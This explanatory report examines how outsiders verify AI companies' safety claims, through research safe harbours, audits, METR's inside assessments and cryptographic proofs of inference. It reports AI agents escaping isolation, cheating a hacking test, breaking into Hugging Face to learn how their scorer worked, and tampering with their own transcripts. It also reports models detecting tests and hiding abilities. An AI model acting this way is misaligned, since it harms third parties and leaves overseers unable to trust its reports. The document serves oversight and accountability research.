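Many useful discoveries come from people whom no company invited. They risk losing their accounts if they send harmful requests, and they may fear a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed seven AI companies' policies and enforcement to identify obstacles to such work. In an earlier open letter, described in Sumability's *AI Researchers Call for Safe Harbor to Allow Independent Safety Testing*, more than 100 researchers asked companies for a legal and technical safe harbour.

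A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people for good-faith research, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Both protect researchers, whereas the safe harbour that Strauss and colleagues proposed would protect companies that share data. Good faith is hard to recognise because a researcher's jailbreak can be identical to a criminal's. Companies could ask researchers to register beforehand, avoid harming other people and report weaknesses privately before publishing them. But a company that decides who may register can exclude its critics, so an independent body would be a better judge.

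Such protection would make it safer to do the kind of work that exposed the filters in Chinese chatbots. But protected researchers would still get the same product as everybody else, so they couldn't measure how often Astra or Fable refuses with the filters off.

### When the model recognises the test

Even a tester with every kind of access sees only how a model behaves during testing. Models can sometimes detect a test, and may then behave better than usual. Suppose B's model detected that half of the 200 requests were a test and refused all of those. The middle row would show 40 failures instead of 80, making B's training look more effective than it is.

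Testers can reduce the problem for refusals by using requests that closely resemble real ones. The problem is harder to solve for claims about what a model does when it works alone for hours, because a company's systems are difficult to imitate convincingly. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model might also hide an ability during a test, so even the run without safety training could give too low a figure.

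Reading the model's reasoning or its internal numbers may reveal some of this, but such methods can be unreliable. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind of lie, some detectors did worse when given access to more of the model. Logs of ordinary work avoid part of the problem, since ordinary work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested, but the logs contain few of the rare and dangerous situations that tests are meant to create.

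## What have audits and inside assessments settled so far?

In 2026 outside evaluators worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic and learned things that users could not have worked out from a chatbot's answers. They confirmed some of the companies' statements and corrected others. They also left much unsettled, because the companies limited the questions or removed evidence from the published reports. How much an audit settles depends on what the auditor had to take on trust, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for describing that.

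### Four levels of assurance

In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, an outside party rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks rely on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit should cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

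The auditor should also examine the whole company, not only the product it sells. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had failed to run on some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* identifies that traffic as contractors' conversations. Someone who tested only the public version of Claude during that period could have correctly reported that the filters were working.

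The four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, describe how far an auditor depends on the company:

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides, mostly about one system | Best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, because the auditor sees more non-public evidence and more of the organisation | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
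| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Little enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Not yet feasible |

Suppose an auditor compares a model's refusals with the filter on and off. At AAL-1, the auditor would probably have to accept the company's word that the filter was off and that customers use the same model. At AAL-2, the auditor could check both claims against deployment records and interviews, but the company would still have written the records. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out a swapped model or a doctored log.

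Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of the time at AAL-1 because most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. Companies that granted more access did so under individual contracts, whose terms were rarely public, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, presumably in part because the audited company owns the computers, the weights and the logs. The paper calls for research and pilot projects to change that.

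The paper's contributors include staff from AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, which all evaluate or audit AI companies. They are well placed to know what an auditor needs, but their organisations would gain work if companies and governments adopted the proposal.

### One month inside four companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of the assessment work inside AI companies that the public can read about. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the AI agents that the companies use internally and the risk that these agents might start operating outside their developer's control. METR says that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

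Four competitors agreed to take part in one assessment, but it covered only 16 February to 16 March. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and in July some of its agents broke into another company. Both events came after the assessment period, so even a perfect assessment could not have included them. Brundage and colleagues had recommended that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. A new model or a serious incident would then trigger another review.

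### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, but did not know which model was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own and had escaped from a test (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Eight days later OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, were assessing how the models had behaved.

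In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board.

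The investigators could also explain the attack, because OpenAI gave them the agents' written reasoning. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the secret code that proves success, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

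About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity filters for the test, but the model presumably kept its safety training, since it was not a helpful-only version. Some Sol agents still joined the attack. This is rare public evidence of how a closed model behaves without its filters, but it shows little about how Sol would answer a single harmful request, because the agents were working in a large group and assigning one another tasks.

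OpenAI originally allowed two days for the work. After the investigators found gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. They then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. They no longer had to rely on OpenAI's word that the collection was nearly complete, but they still relied on its assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts.

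No team could have read all this material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read 1,300 transcripts. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They found errors in the agents' analysis, thought they had probably missed others, and could not rule out that Sol had lied to them.

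The agents had also tampered with their transcripts, at least 96 of which showed an agent running one command when it had run another. The cases that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary under the same title that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and had mostly been trying to fool the scorer. Even so, the discovery weakens the case for settling disputes such as the one over Claude's code by publishing the logs, which works only if neither people nor the model could have altered them.

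The inquiry left out much of what a customer or regulator would want to know. OpenAI added one of the seven questions agreed for the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how badly Hugging Face's security was compromised, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The inquiry also excluded the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also published its own report, which the investigators did not see beforehand or check.

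ThreatCluster's *AI Models Breach Containment, Hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta models also gained unauthorised access to systems. Wijk and colleagues examined only the attack by OpenAI's agents, so their findings can't show whether the other intrusions had the same cause.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The most detailed test of an audit so far concerns a claim about the limits of current models. If each model speeds up the research that produces the next one, people have less time to find out whether the new model is safe. In the public version of its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but estimated it at less than a factor of two.

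A factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staffed the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is about half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the scores of unreleased models.

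*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, this looks closer to AAL-2 than most earlier work, but METR still depended on records that Anthropic produced.

METR's main measurement uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

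Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

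From all its evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

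### The public wording and the private wording

METR could also read the private version of Anthropic's August report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

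The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not a lie. But it left out the uncertainty, the part that mattered to anyone wondering whether the company had reached its threshold. Readers would have concluded that Anthropic was below a factor of two, when according to the private version it might already have been above.

In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR (2026) had been harsher about the report's February edition, judging in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

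An inside assessment can compare a company's public statements with its private ones, which a test of the model cannot do. The same kind of comparison could have helped in the disputes over Fable 5's hidden limits and the alleged sabotage of customers' code.

### What Anthropic removed, and what readers could still check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential details that might help its rivals speed up. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material.

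Readers could still examine the benchmark analysis and METR's alternative estimates, and test Anthropic's public models, but those models do not settle the question. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public results alone could reflect a single jump with the first Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. Internal models' scores make that explanation much less likely, but outsiders cannot reproduce those scores.

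METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup were also redacted. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in this assessment and did not see the full version, tried a rough check. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so doubling progress through better methods alone might mean finding improvements two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of finding improvements rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase would take four to nine times as much labour.

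Cotra raised this to about ten because useful ideas become harder to find. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's employees had said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster. The two figures are close, but Cotra's depends on a very simple formula, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Their agreement makes METR's conclusion a little more plausible, but it doesn't replace the evidence that Anthropic removed.

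Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than most, because publishing details of how it improves its models could speed up the race it says it wants to slow. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But as with the limits on Fable 5, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic made a particular deletion for safety or for commercial advantage.

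The redactions are a greater loss because the hidden evidence was not clear-cut. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to weigh it. The METR team was not unanimous. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but the redactions prevent them from examining it. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

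### A company can lack a veto and still remove the evidence

On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that evaluators would see information too sensitive to publish, and would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

The six-member team had company equipment and desks. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that the company could still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Both were right, and the November assessment reflected both terms. METR kept control of its methods and published its main conclusions, while Anthropic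 decided how much of the supporting evidence the public would see.

"Certain sensitive findings" sounds narrower than "any non-public information", which the November terms allowed to be redacted, but the difference may only reflect the news report's wording. The November terms closely resemble those OpenAI had set for the Hugging Face inquiry. Both let the investigators describe the broad scope and terms of the work and state whether important information was missing. OpenAI used its right to redact sparingly in the Hugging Face inquiry, so readers saw much more of the evidence. The contract alone therefore gives little idea of how informative a report will be.

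In November, METR had the right to describe the redactions, so it could at least tell readers that its conclusions depended on evidence they would not see. This was an improvement on an earlier review of Anthropic's February report. That report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He suggested that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Brundage and colleagues likewise propose that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Officials could then judge the redacted evidence without showing it to Anthropic's competitors.

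### How independent is METR?

METR took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for these assessments, so neither company could threaten to withhold a fee. It did accept free use of their models, which amounted to about $400,000 of computing in six days during the Hugging Face inquiry. METR says AI companies have also given it access and tokens for its wider research and engineering, and few nonprofits could easily replace that kind of support.

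People also move between auditors and AI companies. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had received a job offer there and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account, but Brundage and colleagues also want a cooling-off period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company, in either direction. Few people understand frontier models, so such a rule would make auditors harder to hire.

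Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they assess or depending on it financially. METR still depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect future invitations. It criticised the redactions anyway, and had already found fault with the February report. This is decent evidence that METR does not simply approve what it reads, though outsiders cannot tell which criticisms an evaluator decided not to make.

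Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result would have been useful in the dispute over whether AI companies believe their own warnings, because a company can't use the computing power it devotes to safety to get ahead.

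More evaluators would reduce reliance on METR's judgment. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choices but pointed out that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

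### Who would check the auditors?

Financial auditing offers a useful comparison. Shortly before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning more from other services to Enron than from the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting what else auditors could sell to their clients and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

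Investors don't see most of the evidence behind a financial audit, but the board's inspectors can read the auditor's working papers and penalise poor work. A similar inspector from outside METR and Anthropic could have judged whether the redacted evidence in METR's assessment supported the estimate, without making that evidence public.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose a separate accreditation programme with different grades and specialities. Such a body could require every company to accept the same terms, making it harder for them to shop around for a lenient auditor. The body would matter more once Illinois begins requiring annual audits in 2028.

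METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

The proposals for inside assessments differ mainly in what the evaluator would do. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous work, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. The work would begin with the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions, and the models' alignment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would instead have the evaluator start from the company's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one.

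In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. AI companies also rarely make claims precise enough to disprove. An auditor could therefore offer only an opinion, and if the evidence stayed secret, other researchers could not use it to develop better methods. On this view, the redactions at Anthropic did lasting damage because they kept useful data from researchers who might have worked out how to measure the acceleration properly.

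Cotra's objection is strong for forecasts about loss of control, but weaker for claims about filters. An auditor can already count how often a model gives harmful help with its filter on and with it off, and the company can state the expected result in advance. METR's published assessments have mainly covered agents inside the companies and the speed of research, and the Hugging Face inquiry explicitly excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Neither the assessments nor the inquiry measured how much of an ordinary user's protection comes from safety training and how much from a filter.

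## Can cryptography prove which model and filters produced an answer?

Evaluators who test a closed model usually can't confirm that customers get the same one, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Cryptography could let them rely less on the company's own records by giving them a calculation that anyone can check. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for what it calls provable inference (inference is the work a model does to produce an answer).

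### How a proof can work without the weights

The company starts by publishing a commitment, a short code that fixes one exact set of weights without revealing them. In practice, nobody can find a different set that fits the same code or work out the weights from the code. FlashProve's test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion weights, which take up about 200 gigabytes at four bits each. The commitment is a download of about 6.5 megabytes.

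The company supplies an answer along with a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets anyone check that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed weights produce a particular output from a particular text. The customer's computer checks the file against the commitment, the text and the output, and never receives the weights.

To make the proof, the company's software records every intermediate number in the calculation and encodes the record as polynomials, which are expressions like x² + 3x + 1. It also expresses the rules of the calculation as equations between polynomials. The two sides of every equation are the same polynomial exactly when the record is correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a checker can catch a fake by comparing the two sides at a random point, without repeating the calculation.

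*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve works in a system of about 1.8 × 10^19 numbers, each stored as a 64-bit value. If a fake led to polynomials of degree one million, the two sides could agree at no more than a million of those numbers. A check at one random point would therefore miss the fake with probability at most 10^6 / (1.8 × 10^19), or about one in 18 trillion.

If the company chose the points to be checked, it could prepare a fake that passes there. Its software must therefore commit to the whole record first, and a fixed formula then derives the points from that commitment. The software also mixes random numbers into the record, so the few values the checker sees look random and reveal nothing about the weights.

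### What FlashProve can prove so far

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a defence against routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with the text. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's weights for each token, about 17 billion for Maverick. On a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together. For one request, the speed falls to about 17 tokens a second, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, so a customer would wait about a minute for a proof of the longest request FlashProve can handle.

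Pogorelec reports that making the commitment takes about 39 minutes. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times as much as running it on a server at the heaviest load tested.

A FlashProve proof only partly establishes that a particular model wrote a particular answer. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words. According to Solberg, a proof under the default settings checks only that a single token is the one the model ranks highest after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Chatbots normally pick at random among several likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that choice. If the company cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter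 reply.

Rounding is another difficulty. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results vary slightly with the software and with how many requests a chip handles at once. A proof needs exact results, so FlashProve uses a version of Maverick converted to whole numbers. On two sets of text, the whole-number version's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to customers or accept that it could not prove some honest answers. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that these failures could also leak information about the hidden calculation.

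Anyone checking an answer also has to trust the software. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

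No closed model offers such proofs to its users yet. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that no laboratory, including Anthropic, plans to deploy FlashProve.

### Earlier proofs and secure hardware

FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. According to Constantin, the only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, which FlashProve at full speed would prove in about nine seconds. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that zkLLM, a well-known earlier system, took roughly 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model. That is 0.44 seconds per token, nearly 50 times as long as FlashProve takes for Maverick, which uses slightly more weights per token, though the hardware was different.

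Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole replies, including the random choice of tokens and the point where the reply stops. It proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so it suits open models. The startup Attestable announced another system in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, it handles 16,000 tokens, but Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results on a single H100.

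Secure hardware is an alternative that takes much less computation. A secure chip encrypts the memory a program uses, to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing it. The chip also computes a code from the program as it loads and signs that code with a key the manufacturer built in. A customer who receives the signed code can compare it with one the company published. Engineers call this attestation. In 2024, researchers at Phala, which sells such services, measured a slowdown below 7% on H100 GPUs for most language model requests.

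| Method | Largest model in the reported tests | Reported cost | What a checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | The mathematics and the software |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion in use per token | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | The mathematics and the software |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times normal computing time | The mathematics and the software |
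| Secure hardware | 70 billion | Usually under 7% extra | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine |

Attestation can cover ordinary software as easily as a model, so a company could include its filters without new mathematics. Song objects that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys, firmware and protection against leaks, and that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

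Physical access is a bigger weakness here than in most uses of secure hardware, because the people customers distrust are the ones who can open the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from servers with current Intel and AMD chips. A company could use such a key to sign a false statement about what it was running. An independent data centre or regular inspections would make that harder.

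### Checking one answer for silent routing

A customer who chose GPT-4o in September 2025 might have suspected that a stricter model had replied. If OpenAI had published a cryptographic commitment for each model, the customer could have asked for a proof that GPT-4o wrote the message. OpenAI could not have produced that proof if the other model had written the message, but it could have confirmed the switch with a proof against the other model's commitment. Unlike the statistical tests for substituted models, a proof establishes which model wrote a single message.

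Proofs would also have revealed the hidden limits on Fable 5. Each method Anthropic named changes either the prompt or the calculation, so no weakened answer would have had a valid proof for the original weights and the user's own text. But a missing proof would not be enough to show that an answer had been weakened, because with today's systems the answer might be too long to prove or the rounding might differ.

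Proving every answer would be expensive, but a company could prove a random sample. Suppose it secretly routes 1% of its traffic and an outsider picks 300 past answers at random. The chance that at least one of them was routed is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For limits as rare as the 0.03% Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, the outsider would need about 10,000 answers for the same chance. The company would have to sign every answer when it sends it, so that it couldn't substitute a better one after learning which the outsider had picked. At FlashProve's cost, proving one answer in a hundred would raise the company's computing bill by 72 to 94%, and proving one in ten thousand would raise it by less than 1%.

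Song's FlashProve-Next applies sampling within a single answer. The company runs its model as usual and proves only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation. If half of the work is faked, the probability that 105 random pieces all miss the fake is 0.5^105. Even after 2^64 tries, a company would have at most about a 2^−41 chance of success, or one in two trillion. However, a company could fake just under half of the work in every answer and still pass. Sending the whole message to a cheaper model would fail the check.

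### Adding the system prompt and the filters

A proof about the model alone has to specify the text the model received, including the system prompt, so the company needs to commit to the prompt as well. It could then prove that the model received the committed prompt followed by the user's exact message. Song's design works this way and also keeps the model's chain of thought private. The prototype is much more limited than the design. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

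Song leaves filters that run as separate classifiers out of the first version, but suggests that a company could commit to each one as a model of its own. To cover a filter properly, the company would have to:

1. commit to the filter's weights and to the score at which it blocks;
2. prove what score the filter gave this request or answer;
3. prove that the surrounding software obeyed the result, showing the model's text if the score was low enough and a block notice otherwise.

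Without the last step, the company could run the committed filter and ignore its result, or add another, undisclosed filter. The model's proof would also need to cover a probe like the one in Fable 5.1, because the probe uses the model's internal numbers. A router, like a filter, would need a commitment to its rule and a proof of its decision.

A complete proof of this kind would show whether the model wrote a particular refusal or a filter replaced the model's answer, which black-box access cannot show. In system B, the invented example that blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests, users who pooled their proofs could count about 60 refusals by the model and 39 blocks by the filter. They could do this only if the filter checks answers rather than requests, because the model writes nothing in reply to a blocked request. Even then, a refusal by the model may be due to the system prompt.

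### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof identifies the program that ran but doesn't show that the program is safe. A commitment also doesn't record how the company produced the weights. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the proof can show that the refusal came from the weights, but the company may have caused it through safety training or by removing chemistry from the training data.

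In the dispute over Claude's code, proofs about individual answers could confirm Arbus's statement about what happens "at serving time" by showing that researchers and other customers got answers from the same weights with nothing added. Such proofs could not confirm his denial about training, because any harmful behavior trained into the weights would be part of the committed model.

Proofs for customers also don't reveal which models a company runs internally. Constantin reports that regulators might use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. Regulators would also need to know how many chips the company has and how busy each one was, because a company would not volunteer proofs of work it wanted to hide. Song's proof shows only that the company holds a valid record of the calculation, not which machine produced it.

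### Tying the audited model to the deployed one

A commitment also doesn't establish that the model is the one the company names. A company could publish a commitment to a cheap model under an expensive model's name from the start, and every proof would pass. Someone independent has to examine the model and confirm that the commitment matches it.

An audit could show which model and filters produced an answer if the company first published cryptographic commitments to the model, the system prompt and each filter. The auditor would test the model with the filters off, receive a proof with each answer, and name the commitment in the report. Customers could then check the proofs for their own answers against the same commitment. If the company changed the model after the audit, new proofs would no longer match the report. The commitments would have to be in a public log so that the company could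 not show the auditor one commitment and customers another.

The heavy computation that proofs require hardly matters for an audit. The three-version test sends 200 requests three times to each version, for a total of 1,800. FlashProve could prove them in 75 batches, which would take under five hours on one H100 for a model like Maverick. The 1,024-token limit is more serious, because it rules out tests of long jailbreaks and agents.

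Each FlashProve commitment can also serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests, before the company has to publish another. The auditor would then need to confirm that the new commitment contains the same weights, perhaps by repeating the 39-minute calculation on the company's premises.

Secure hardware can also link an audit to the model customers use. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl, Daniel Hugenroth, Bill Marino and Alastair Beresford proposed running the whole audit inside a protected machine. The company loads its weights and the auditor loads the test questions, and neither can read what the other loaded. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the score to that exact model and test, and customers can later check that they are using the same model. Their prototype ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

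With either method, even a harmless update to the weights changes the code. Companies update their models often, so they would have to repeat the audit each time or persuade customers that the old result still applied.

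## Would the public accept a verified answer?

Very few customers could judge a cryptographic proof themselves. The others could run the program that checks it, but they would have to trust the people who wrote the program and the mathematicians who call it sound. Audits have the same weakness. Someone who distrusts Anthropic and hears that METR has confirmed one of its claims has to decide whether to trust METR. If another organisation vouches for METR, they have to decide whether to trust that organisation too.

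### Who vouches for the auditor?

People depend all the time on experts whose evidence they haven't seen, as the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). A layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, without having seen any of the expert's evidence. Asking a second expert about the first only lengthens the chain of trust, which is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. For a claim about a filter, that means someone who has run the model with the filter off.

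Hardwig argued that a person who accepted only what they had checked themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

But he accepted that laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert when they have reason to doubt the expert's honesty or neutrality. He noted that such doubts matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the argument. This helps explain why people in disputes about AI so quickly start arguing about motives.

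The evaluators now face similar doubts. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

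SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Some of the evidence came from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, thought Hardwig had made lay trust in experts sound blinder than it is. His paper *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that people can use to choose between experts without becoming experts themselves. The table applies them to AI evaluators.

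| Kind of evidence | What a doubter could look for |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Does the evaluator answer critics' objections, or leave them standing? |
| Agreement from other experts | Did other evaluators reach the same result separately? |
| Ratings and credentials | Has anyone competent accredited or inspected the evaluator? |
| Interests and biases | Who pays the evaluator, and who are its friends? |
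| Track record | Did its earlier findings hold up? |

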